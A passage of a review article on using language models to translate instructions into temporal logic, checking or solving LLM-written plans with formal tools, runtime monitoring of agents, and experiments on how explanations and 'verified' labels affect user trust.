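Fifteen of the 36 sentences had the same structure as an example in LTLGuard's collection, and removing those examples reduced its correct answers by a third. The 50% is therefore a better estimate of its accuracy on new sentences. User corrections produced the largest gain in the table, but this depends on the user being able to recognise a wrong part.

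Small changes in wording also changed the translation. The best configuration translated "Every message is eventually delivered" correctly, but it translated "No message is left undelivered" as □delivered, which requires delivery at every step.

Larger models do better but are still unreliable. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from seven software documents and asked six models to translate each one five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any reasonable reading. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 75% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 81%. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better, and 15 requirements are too few to rank the models with confidence.

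One requirement allows an operator to override an automatic mode by hand, except under two special conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong translation was □((automatic ∧ ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) ⇒ ○override), which requires the system to allow the override when neither condition applies. When either condition does apply, the premise is false, so the implication is true whether or not the override is allowed. A system that always allows the override therefore satisfies the formula, even though the requirement was meant to forbid it in those two cases.

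Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. The models got this right 27% of the time, and tended to formalise one half and drop the other. By contrast, they always got a long requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens right, because its wording closely follows the structure of LTL.

The models also chose awkward propositions. For instance, some introduced "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions instead of using one and its negation. Unless someone adds a rule linking the two, synthesis has to cover the case where both are true.

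At least one of five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, depending on the model. This helps only if somebody can tell which one is correct, and Siu's participants were bad at that sort of judgement.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, let the software decline to translate. It gives each translation a suspicion score between 0 and 1, accepts the translation if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise returns nothing. The score is the average of two checks:

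- **Back-translation.** GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the result agrees with the original instruction.
- **Repeated sampling.** The translator produces five formulas, and software works out what share of them fall outside the largest group of equivalent ones.

Neither check is enough alone. A model can misread a sentence the same way every time, and 37.5% of the consistent STL translations were wrong. Combining the checks helps somewhat. Given one wrong and one correct STL translation, the combined score ranks the wrong one as more suspicious 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

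The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses calibration examples, here instructions with known correct formulas. Suppose there are n examples, and a threshold would accept k wrong translations among them. The method takes the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the user is willing to run. With 200 examples and a risk of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong translations. The extra 1 allows for the new instruction, whose correct formula nobody knows yet.

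Wang and colleagues prove that the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong is then at most α. This guarantee covers less than it may seem to.

The risk percentage is a share of all instructions, not just the accepted ones. At a risk of 10%, the software accepted 34.7% of the STL instructions. The guarantee would allow 10 wrong translations per 100 instructions, and if all 10 were among the roughly 35 accepted, 29% of the formulas reaching the robot would be wrong. The actual error rate can be lower. In the hardest group of instructions for SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations between objects, the software rejected 23%, and 8.8% of all translations were accepted but wrong. About 11% of the accepted translations were therefore wrong, compared with 31% when the software accepted everything.

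The guarantee is also an average over random choices of calibration examples, so a particular threshold can do worse. It holds only if new instructions come from the same source as the calibration examples (strictly, if they are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference). To test this, Wang and colleagues calibrated on STL instructions of one difficulty and tested on another. In four of the six combinations, more than 10% of translations were accepted and wrong, with a maximum of 15.1%. A filter that rejects unusual instructions before translation brought three of these four below 10% but didn't help with the worst.

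Finally, "wrong" means not equivalent to the benchmark's formula, which is somebody else's interpretation of the sentence. The benchmark has conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so no software that sees only the sentence could get all of those right.

GPT-5.2 got between 50% and 65% of the LTL translations wrong. That was too many errors for any threshold to satisfy a limit of 10%, and the software rejected every instruction. Newcomb and Ochoa gave the same model fewer examples in the prompt and found that it translated 83% of their LTL requirements correctly. However, they accepted any reasonable reading, while the benchmark requires a formula equivalent to its own, and the sentences also differ. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a single accuracy figure about how well a model will translate its nurses' orders.

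### Asking the user

Only the user knows what she meant, so at some point the software has to ask her. The simplest way is to show her the back-translation instead of having another model judge it, since model judges can be unreliable. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with those of human experts on translations into a logic about what groups of agents can achieve together. The models that translated best were the least reliable judges, because they rejected too many formulas that matched the sentence.

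But a back-translation can reproduce the ambiguity that caused the mistake. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can translate "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" without revealing what they take "until" to mean. The nurse would approve that sentence whether or not she thinks green has to come on. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula, and found the explanations useful in their own checking. They also recommend a tool that draws an LTL formula as a timeline, but they tested neither the explanations nor the tool on users.

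Example runs avoid this difficulty because they contain no "until" or "eventually" to misread. Andresel and colleagues note that "every request is followed by a grant" might mean a grant in the same step, in the next step, or at any later step. Three short runs, each with one request and one grant, distinguish these meanings.

| When the grant comes | Same step: □(request ⇒ grant) | Next step: □(request ⇒ ○grant) | Any later step: □(request ⇒ ○◇grant) |
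|---|---|---|---|
| With the request | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One step later | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Three steps later | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The user only has to say which runs are acceptable. If she accepts all three, she means Pnueli's □(request ⇒ ◇grant) rather than any of these formulas. Pnueli's formula allows a grant at the time of the request or later. Andresel and colleagues describe a research tool, LLMon, that uses such distinguishing runs to settle what a requirement means.

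People also seem to judge single runs fairly well. When Greenman's 57 students judged whether a run satisfied a formula, 64 of their 513 answers showed a misconception. A nurse would have an easier job, because she would compare the run with what she intended rather than with a formula.

Software can separate two formulas by searching for a run that satisfies the first and violates the second. This requires at least two different candidates. If a model makes the same mistake in all five attempts, the candidates agree and there is no such run to ask the user about. A designer could avoid this by always including the standard misreadings, such as the weak "until", among the candidates.

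The number of questions also matters, because users are unlikely to answer a long list of them before giving a robot a simple task. Wang and colleagues' ConformalNL2LTL builds the formula in steps and passes only the uncertain steps to a stronger model or to the user.

### When an impossible task reveals a mistranslation

An explanation of why a task is impossible can also expose a translation error. Andresel and colleagues gave their software three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. It takes all three to produce a conflict, because the first two are compatible if nobody ever makes a request. But the model translated "no request shall be granted" as □¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The formulas were still unsatisfiable, but the conflict was now between the second and third requirements alone.

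A user who reads those two sentences side by side can see that they don't contradict each other, so the translation must be wrong. She doesn't need to know formal logic to see this, as long as the software traces the core back to her own words. If the core makes no sense to her, she has reason to check the translation before giving up any of her orders.

This works only if the mistake produces a conflict. Without the third requirement, the mistranslated formulas would have been satisfiable, and the user would have received no warning. An error that weakens the robot's requirements can't make a possible task impossible. Many of the errors in this section do weaken them, including the missing "always" in □(x ⇒ y) and the override formula. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Synthesis is likely to succeed on such formulas, so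 a user who checks the translation only after a failure will miss the errors.

Unlike a stronger requirement, a stronger assumption makes the task easier. If a translator turns the assumption "the door will be open again and again" into "the door is always open", synthesis returns a controller, but its guarantee no longer holds once somebody shuts the door.

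## Can plans written by language models get the same assurance?

A language model can translate the nurse's orders into formulas, and it can also write the robot's plan. It writes the plan quickly, and the plan usually looks sensible, but there is no proof that it is correct. Researchers have tried to supply one by checking the finished plan, having the model write a formal problem for a solver, or monitoring the agent while it works.

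| Design | What success proves | What failure proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model checker tests the language model's plan. | The plan obeys the formal rules. | This plan breaks a rule. | Whether another plan would work, and whether the formal rules and the formal copy of the plan are right |
| A solver looks for a plan that solves the language model's formal problem. | The plan solves the formal problem. | The formal problem has no solution. | Whether the formal problem matches the request and the facts |
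| A monitor compares the agent's actions with temporal rules. | The agent has broken no rule so far. | The agent has broken a rule. | What the agent will do next, and whether the monitor has recognised events correctly |

Only the solver can show that a task is impossible. When a model checker rejects a language model's plan, a better plan may still exist.

### Checking a finished plan

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, built a system for everyday planning, such as cooking a dinner or scheduling a week. It works as follows:

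1. GPT-4 writes a plan from the user's request.
2. A rule translator, which also runs on GPT-4, extracts the rules from the request and fits each one into an LTL template for a category such as "sequential order". It converts the result into the input language of the model checker PRISM, then turns it back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for new versions of the others.
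3. The user sets a slider for each rule. At 100%, a plan that breaks the rule is invalid.
4. The software converts the plan into PRISM's language, and the model checker tests each state of the plan against the rules.
5. The user and GPT-4 both receive the list of broken rules, and GPT-4 tries again. After three attempts, the user can change the rules or the sliders and start over.

In the main example, a counsellor must bring three family members, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, from a waiting room to a counselling room. Under the hospital's rules, the counsellor must escort them one at a time. Ben is in conflict with the other two, so the counsellor may not leave him alone with either of them.

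The user in the example sets every slider to 100%. GPT-4's first few plans fail, so she lowers one hospital safety rule to 50%, thinking that the counsellor might take Ann and Cal together. This was unnecessary, because the task can be done in seven walks under the original rules. The counsellor takes Ben across, returns alone, takes Ann across and brings Ben back. The counsellor then takes Cal across, returns alone and takes Ben across again.

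A search would have found them immediately, because four people can be arranged in two rooms in only 16 ways, and the rules permit 10 of those. The model checker could have done this search, but VeriPlan uses it only to check GPT-4's plans.

The sliders also change what a "valid" verdict means. If a rule's slider is set below 100%, breaking that rule produces a warning but doesn't invalidate the plan. The software also checks only a random sample of the rules, and is less likely to include those with low settings. A plan may therefore break a rule and pass without a warning because the software never checked that rule.

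Even a rule at 100% may not enforce what the user meant, because the user approves an English sentence while the checker uses the LTL formula behind it. One template is for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. On the most natural reading, its formula requires a party then or at any later time, so a plan that puts the party on Friday would pass.

### What twelve users thought of it

Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each worked on two of three scenarios (the counselling task, a dinner and a week's schedule) and tried four versions of the software in each, in random order. The versions were the full system, one without sliders, one that didn't let users check and correct the rules, and plain GPT-4. After each version, participants used seven-point scales to rate the quality of the output, the software's usefulness and ease of use,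 and their satisfaction with it.

The full system had the highest ratings. The table shows the p-values where the difference from the full system was statistically significant.

| Version | Perceived quality | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | – | 0.047 | – | – |
| No checking of rules by the user | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.007 | – |
| Plain GPT-4 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.010 | – |

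The interviews help explain the middle row. All 12 participants said that checking the rules gave them a sense of control. Several welcomed the rigidity, including one who said that "having these rigid boundaries felt like it was getting better accuracy". Five participants couldn't correct the rules and gave up after at most two attempts. One of them reasoned that they would have to double-check every plan anyway, which is sound because checking a plan against the wrong rules proves nothing useful.

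Seven participants found the sliders valuable for scheduling, where priorities shift, but people saw less use for them in the hospital task. One participant nevertheless chose 70% for the rule that nobody walks unaccompanied, explaining, "I was trying to negotiate". Four participants didn't know what the percentages did.

These ratings measure how good the plans seemed. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the plans were correct, so the study can't show that verification improved them. They also didn't test a version that lacked only the model checker, because the other features depend on it. The gap between the full system and plain GPT-4 might therefore come from the checker, the rule list, or a layout that participants much preferred to a "wall of text". The result for the sliders is also weak (p = 0.047), given that the study made a dozen such comparisons.

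GPT-4 was released in 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with a 2026 model. A current model would probably solve the counselling puzzle on its first attempt, and users would then see far fewer rejected plans.

Ten of the 12 wanted the software to suggest how to fix a failed plan. VeriPlan's model checker can't do this reliably because it reports the rules that one plan broke, which may not be the rules that conflict. In the counselling task, no rules conflicted.

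### Letting a solver find the plan

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a solver, rather than the language model, produces the plan. The model first turns a travel request into a list of steps in English, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 4". It then turns each step into code that looks up flights, hotels and prices and states the requirements for Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false propositions. Z3 either finds an itinerary or returns an unsatisfiable core. The model's prompt includes three worked examples for it to follow.

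Hao and colleagues used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States. A plan counts only if it meets every requirement, including common-sense ones. These are the results for the 180 requests in the validation set, all of which are possible:

| Method | Language model | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan | GPT-4 | 4.4% |
| Model writes the plan | o1-preview | 10.0% |
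| Solver finds the plan | Mistral Large | 66.7% |
| Solver finds the plan | GPT-4 | 93.3% |
| Solver finds the plan | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% |

They also cite LLM-Modulo, where external critics test the model's plan and return any errors they find, much as VeriPlan's checker does. It reached 20% with GPT-4-Turbo and 65% with o1-preview. So checking helped a lot, but searching for the plan helped more, even with an older model.

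Hao and colleagues say their method is guaranteed to generate a plan if one exists. Given enough time, this is true of the formal problem, but not of the original request. With Claude 3 Opus, the software produced no plan for seven of the 180 requests and an incorrect plan for five. Z3 doesn't return plans that violate the constraints it is given, so the five errors must have come from the code or the facts around it. Across the validation and test sets, 1.3% of requests hit the 30-minute limit, although the average solving time was about 38 seconds.

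Mistakes in the code can also make a possible trip look impossible. If the model's code requires every flight to be non-stop when the user asked for only one non-stop flight, Z3 may correctly prove that no such trip exists, but the proof would be about a trip the user didn't request. Evidence on translation into temporal logic suggests that such errors are common enough to worry about.

### Repairing an impossible trip

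When Z3 reports a conflict, the language model investigates it. In one example, the core points to the first flight. The model finds no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, so it searches for cities that do have one and suggests a different destination. The user can accept, refuse, or say what she would prefer. The model then edits the code, and Z3 runs again.

For the test, the researchers wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas, most with more than one fault, and made 12 TravelPlanner requests impossible. One simulated user accepted every suggestion, while each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. A repair counted as a success if the software produced a feasible plan within ten rounds.

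| Version | Christmas trips | TravelPlanner trips |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Full system, 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Model doesn't see the solver's reasons | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Users only say yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The solver's reasons helped with the Christmas trips but not with users who refused to change their budget. The last row somewhat exaggerates the solver's contribution, because the version without the solver had only one round to make all its suggestions.

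A successful repair also means only that the changed trip is possible. The study included no real travellers, who might reject a plan that replaces both their destination and their airline. Like the conversational planner of Fouilhé and colleagues, the system uses an algorithm to detect conflicts and a language model for the wording. But here the language model also edits the formal problem, so each repair can introduce a new translation error.

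Later systems have come close to these scores without a solver. *TriFlow* (2025) divides the work into retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement, and reports 91.1% on the same 180 requests with GPT-4o. It describes this as matching or slightly exceeding a system it calls FormalVerify, but the figure is below the 93.3% that Hao and colleagues report. TriFlow's rate falls to 80% on the hardest requests. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) found that a refinement step raised the share of correct plans from 25% to 35% in one test and from 20% to 45% in another. How much refinement helps evidently depends on the rest of the system. Refinement also can't prove that a trip is impossible.

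### Monitoring an agent at work

Many agents choose one action, see what happens and then choose the next, so there is no complete plan to check beforehand. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a program called TRAC that monitors such agents. TRAC needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so a company can use it without being able to inspect the model's internals.

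After each step, a labeller, which can be ordinary code or a language model, decides which propositions are true. TRAC then rewrites each LTL rule into what the agent still has to do. Suppose the agent must at some point pick something up and later put something down, written ◇(pickup ∧ ○◇putdown). Once it has picked something up, the rule shrinks to ◇putdown. If a rule shrinks to "false", the agent has permanently broken it. If it shrinks to "true", the agent has permanently satisfied it. Otherwise, the outcome is still undecided.

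TRAC can never give a final verdict on some rules, including Alamdari and colleagues' motivating example, that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice. This is a liveness requirement, so TRAC can never report a violation, and it can never report success either, because another invoice might arrive. A company that wants to catch unpaid invoices has to add a deadline. One rule in the experiments has such a deadline, requiring an agent that takes a knife to cut something within the next four steps.

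The researchers proved that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect. They then measured how accurately six language models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, label events in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Rules | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages by truck | 27 | 77–79% |
| Cooking in a text game | 4 | 87–99% |
| Experiments in a virtual science lab | 5 | 98–99% |

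The larger models were no better than the smaller ones at labelling truck deliveries. About one in five delivery labels was wrong, so the proof's condition clearly failed. A single wrong label can also make TRAC report a permanent violation that never happened. The experiments therefore used a version of TRAC that resets a rule after each verdict and continues.

Even with these labels, TRAC found violations more accurately than language models that judged the whole log alone, as measured by the F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms. TRAC with Qwen 2.5 7B as its labeller beat much larger models working as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order and timing of events as well as with recognising them. However, the correct answers were TRAC's own output from perfect labels, so a judge would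 have lost points if it followed a different convention for counting repeated violations.

A second experiment avoids this problem by asking only whether an artificial log satisfies a rule. For a simple rule such as "A, and later B", small models began to make mistakes when about ten steps separated the events, and were close to guessing when the gap was long. Frontier models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell when the rule had many branches. They had to work without tools, whereas an agent that can run programs could run a monitor like TRAC instead of reading the log.

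A monitor that only reports violations cannot stop an agent from taking a patient's medicine to the wrong room. TRAC can therefore also simulate the agent's next three steps several times and intervene if a violation looks likely. It can pick the best of five alternative actions, remind the agent of the rule, or hand the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules. In every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations with little loss in task performance.

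None of them eliminated the risk. TRAC relies on a forecast from a few samples and, unlike a synthesized safety shield, doesn't prove that the agent can keep obeying the rules after an intervention. Looking three steps ahead may also be too little, since an agent can make a violation unavoidable long before it happens. For example, a truck driver who loads the first delivery behind all the others causes a problem that appears only at the first stop.

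### Do stronger planners still need checking?

Language models have become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa et al., 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 solved none of a set of difficult planning tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360. The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. The tasks were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Gemini did worse when meaningless names replaced the descriptive names in the tasks, but it remained competitive.

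Whether a formal method still improves results seems to depend on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models write the task in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. With GPT-5.4, this method solved every task in three of four test sets and more than 90% in the fourth, while the same model did much worse when it planned directly. With Gemini 3 Flash, both methods averaged about 97%.

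Alamdari and colleagues avoided models so capable that violations would be rare in their intervention experiments. The benefit they measured would presumably have been smaller with the strongest models available.

But a high success rate doesn't show which plans fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved, and Corrêa and colleagues used a validation program to establish which of its plans worked. Without one, a user would have to guess. Checking a plan also takes far less computation than finding it, so there is little reason to stop checking when the planner improves.

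In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 800 travel requests, 267 of them impossible, and scored the answers with fixed rules instead of another language model. Even the best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully satisfactory plan for only 46.2% of the possible trips, and the median model did so for 6.6%.

GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of the impossible trips and gave the right reason. This is good evidence that a current model can often give a useful explanation without a solver. The reasons were fairly simple, though: a hotel or attraction that doesn't exist, a missing direct flight, or a budget below the cheapest possible cost. None resembles the camera order that becomes impossible only because the robot may not enter the lounge. A language model's refusal also isn't a proof, and a user can't tell by reading it whether it belongs to the other 3%.

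On the possible trips, GPT-5.6 mostly avoided the mistakes that weaker models make. It invented a flight, hotel or other item on only about 5% of trips, and scheduled journeys that nobody could complete in time on about 13%. However, it failed to meet travellers' unstated needs on 53.7% of the trips that involved such needs. For example, a request might mention an elderly or disabled traveller, and the model had to work out which facilities the hotel should have.

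Some of these failures may be disagreements with the benchmark, since Qi and colleagues decided which facilities each kind of traveller requires. Still, the pattern suggests that stronger planners make fewer errors, but of different kinds. A formal check of opening times and journeys would catch many of the older kinds of error that remain, but it would approve a hotel that a wheelchair user can't enter unless somebody had written the need for step-free access into the rules.

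## Do guarantees and explanations change users' trust?

A formal check protects a user only if she acts sensibly on its result. Israelsen and Ahmed see promise in Raman and colleagues' robot, which explains why it can't carry out a task, but they warn that its raw messages don't account for how users will respond. A nurse who learns that two of her orders conflict may then rely on the robot too much, too little or about the right amount. Few experiments have studied situations like hers, and most of those measure reported trust rather than behavior.

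### Asking people and watching them

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei et al., 2025) divides measures of trust into questionnaires, observed behaviour, and bodily signals such as heart rate and eye movements. Bodily signals are hard to interpret. Most researchers use questionnaires because they cost little and are easy to repeat during a task.

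In one experiment, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched building materials or counted bricks in a storage area. Participants filled in a 14-item questionnaire several times and chose whether to give the robot the task again. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Questionnaire scores showed that trust recovered 44% of what it had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from items about interaction and communication, while belief in the robot's competence recovered only partly. Even this partial recovery was more than the apology justified, because the apology contained no information about whether the robot would count correctly next time.

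Other researchers measure trust through behavior instead of asking about it. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a coin game by Wu and colleagues that measured trust by how many coins players entrusted to an opponent, knowing they could lose them. Players risked more coins when they knew the opponent was a computer than when they believed it was human, although both opponents were programs.

People's reported trust can differ from their behaviour, as it did in the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues on performance feedback. A rating usually covers the robot in general, while a decision to delegate also depends on the task, the stakes, how busy the person is and how well they could do the job themselves. Because of these other factors, behaviour isn't a pure measure of trust either; for example, a busy nurse may send a robot she distrusts.

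A good behavioural test gives people a real alternative and a penalty for choosing badly. Suppose a successful delivery by the robot earns 10 points, a failed one loses 10, and carrying the package by hand earns 2. Sending the robot is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 60%. An experimenter who knows the true chance can classify every wrong choice as overtrust or distrust, which isn't possible with a questionnaire score of 7 out of 10 because there is no correct score to compare it with.

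### A robot that declines to help

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to an explained refusal. In it, 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to come to a fire that needed them both, because it was helping another character leave the building.

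Nineteen of the players got only the message "I'm busy" from the robot. The other 19 read that it couldn't come yet because it first had to help someone evacuate. After that, the game was the same for both groups. Players rated their trust in the robot nine times, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Average trust | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
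| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to limit the initial loss of trust, which was 3.2 points among players who read it and 3.9 among those who did not. By the end, however, players who had read the reason had regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others had regained only about half. The difference between the groups' final ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and weigh the reason afterwards. Both groups also saw the robot help with more fires after the refusal, which probably accounts for part of the recovery in each.

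A 20-question survey before and after the game gave weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Average scores fell by 6.35 points in the group that wasn't given the reason (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 points in the group that was (p = 0.090). These declines differ by about half a point, and the paper doesn't report a direct comparison of them. Webb and colleagues take the result as further evidence for the explanation because only the first decline was significant, but that doesn't show that the groups differ.

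The survey and the ratings also had different starting points. Players filled in the first survey before the training session, so it measured their expectations of a robot they hadn't yet worked with. This may be why the group that read the reason had a lower survey score at the end of the game even though its ratings had recovered.

The longer message differed from the curt "I'm busy" in more than its reason, since it was also more polite and appealed to a rescue. A third group given a polite message with no reason would have shown how much of the benefit came from politeness. The experiment also didn't test a false reason, so it can't show whether an invented excuse would have worked as well.

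This is indirect evidence about users whose tasks are impossible. In the refusal that Webb and colleagues scripted, the robot was able to help but chose to do something else first, which made players doubt its commitment to the team. A proof of impossibility concerns what the robot can do, and it arrives before the task starts, when the user has lost little, so it might damage trust less. But the players only had to wait 30 seconds, whereas the nurse has to give up or change one of her orders.

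Players also had to use the robot for the shared fires, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that some might have avoided it if they could. This forced use may have helped trust recover, because everyone saw the robot working again.

Two earlier findings they cite matter for explanations of impossible tasks. Bai and Chen compared explanations for a robot's departure from a person's directions and found that blaming external factors repaired trust best. A minimal core nearly always lists causes other than the robot's intentions, such as the user's orders or the layout of the building, so it might restore trust even if it were wrong. Esterwood and Robert found that no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust after repeated violations. This is a concern for software that reports one conflict at a time, because a user who resolves the first conflict may then get a second refusal.

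### Showing what a robot can't do

A robot can explain its limits through motion instead of words, as a simulated robot did in *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018). If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its gripper on the cup and repeatedly raises its elbow. The software searches for a motion in which the elbow, shoulder and base imitate what the gripper would have done if the task had been possible. Computing the motion takes between half a second and a few seconds, so a robot could do it during a task.

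In the main experiment, 120 people watched videos of impossible tasks, including the heavy cup, a locked cabinet and an immovable shelf. Half saw the new motion, and half saw a robot repeat its failed action three times, which was the best existing automatic method.

| | Expressive motion | Repeated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the robot's true goal first among four | 95% | 60% |
| Average rank of the true cause among five | 1.98 | 3.02 |

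The true cause could hardly have come first every time, because one of the other choices was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which looks the same as the cup being too heavy.

Participants then compared the two versions. They rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it again. Yet both robots had failed at the same task and had the same physical limits. The higher ratings may reflect a better grasp of those limits, or people may like a robot that seems to be trying. Participants also found the expressive robot more like an animated character. Kwon and colleagues hope that people who understand one failure will judge more accurately what else the robot can do. To test this, they could have asked participants whether the robot would manage a lighter cup, or let them decide whether to send it for one.

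A robot can also report its limits before it fails. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier robots that warned users through text or displayed their confidence, much like the convoy vehicle in Israelsen and Ahmed's survey. Naderi and colleagues list confidence scores as a method of "trust dampening", which is meant to prevent overtrust.

A percentage suits decisions about delegation. In the delivery game with the 60% threshold, the user should send the robot if it reports a 70% chance of success and carry the package herself if it reports 50%. Designers can check whether the robot succeeds about 70% of the time when it reports 70%. They also need to check whether users act on the reports. If people send the robot equally often at 50% and at 70%, even accurate reports haven't calibrated their trust.

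A synthesized controller could also make this kind of report. Its proof covers every case in which the assumptions are true, so if the sensors and motors also work as modelled, the controller is at least as likely to succeed as the assumptions are to hold. The nurse would find "90%, because the ward door sometimes jams" more useful than "verified".

### When people want a reason

An agent that explained everything would soon annoy its user. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people when they would want an explanation from a kitchen robot. These robots choose their plans by comparing their beliefs with their goals. In one scenario, the user tells the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, leaving the cups on the table.

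Each one-point increase in how much an action surprised people, on a five-point scale, more than tripled the odds that they wanted a reason for it. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so this figure is less certain than the published range of 1.9 to 5.6 suggests.

Participants also rated how useful different explanations would be, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
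|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered to the decision | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher scenario, the relevant circumstance is that the robot can't open the door while holding cups. These ratings favour explanations like minimal cores, which leave out whatever makes no difference. They are discouraging for the hospital robot's answer to "What are you doing?", which names only the current goal.

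Wang and colleagues turned the result about surprise into a rule for the robot. The software keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each action, explains any action that isn't on the list, and then adds it. This avoids repeated explanations in a kitchen, but it would be a poor rule for refusals. If the software treated a refusal as another action, it would explain the first one but could leave the next unexplained, even if it had a different cause.

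The study measured what people thought would be useful in written scenarios, but did not test their understanding or reliance. It does suggest that a refusal is a good time to explain, since a user who expected to be refused wouldn't have given the order.

### What people make of a "verified" label

No published experiment seems to have compared how much users rely on a robot or planner when they are told it is formally verified and when they are not told. Participants in the VeriPlan study rated a system with a model checker higher than plain GPT-4, but the two systems also differed in several other ways. The research agenda *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (2021) found no human-centred studies of how verification affects the use and adoption of software, and warned that a formal guarantee doesn't ensure users' trust.

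Some of the same researchers then ran two studies of password managers, programs that generate and store passwords. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (Carreira, Ferreira, Mendes and a colleague, 2025) reports the results. In the first study, ten people used a version of Bitwarden in which a green icon marked certain features as formally verified, and five others used the ordinary version.

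Six of the ten correctly identified the password generator and the storage as verified. Three thought the whole program was verified, and one of them explained, "I saw the icon in several places". When asked what the icon meant, half mentioned verification and half mentioned some form of security. Participants said they would trust a formally verified password manager more than an unverified one. But the prototype had no verified features, and the researchers had told participants only that some features weren't "fully implemented". The icon may therefore have influenced people even though nothing had been verified, but ten users are too few to estimate how strongly.

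The second study was an online survey of 200 people. It avoided the term "formal verification" and described a program whose features were "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". These are some of the things that people agreed would make them more willing to use a password manager:

| Feature | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| From a familiar, trustworthy company | 81.5% |
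| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |

Carreira and colleagues surveyed people about an imaginary password manager and concluded that users find verification desirable. That is a fair conclusion, but participants only said whether they would be willing to use the product, and none had to trust it with a password. The researchers also invented a "Password Manager Security Group" to see whether people would agree to anything that sounded good, and three-quarters did. Most pairs of features showed no statistically significant difference. The description of the proof contained the word "trustworthy", which makes it close to a leading question. When people explained why they valued mathematical correctness, about a third mentioned mathematics itself, including one who wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie".

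A label also doesn't show whether the proof addresses the right claim. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) present a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which software can check every step. They argue that its verdicts deserve trust only once students have confirmed that it interpreted their reasoning correctly. Students can therefore click on a step in their proof to see, in ordinary language, how the system interpreted it.

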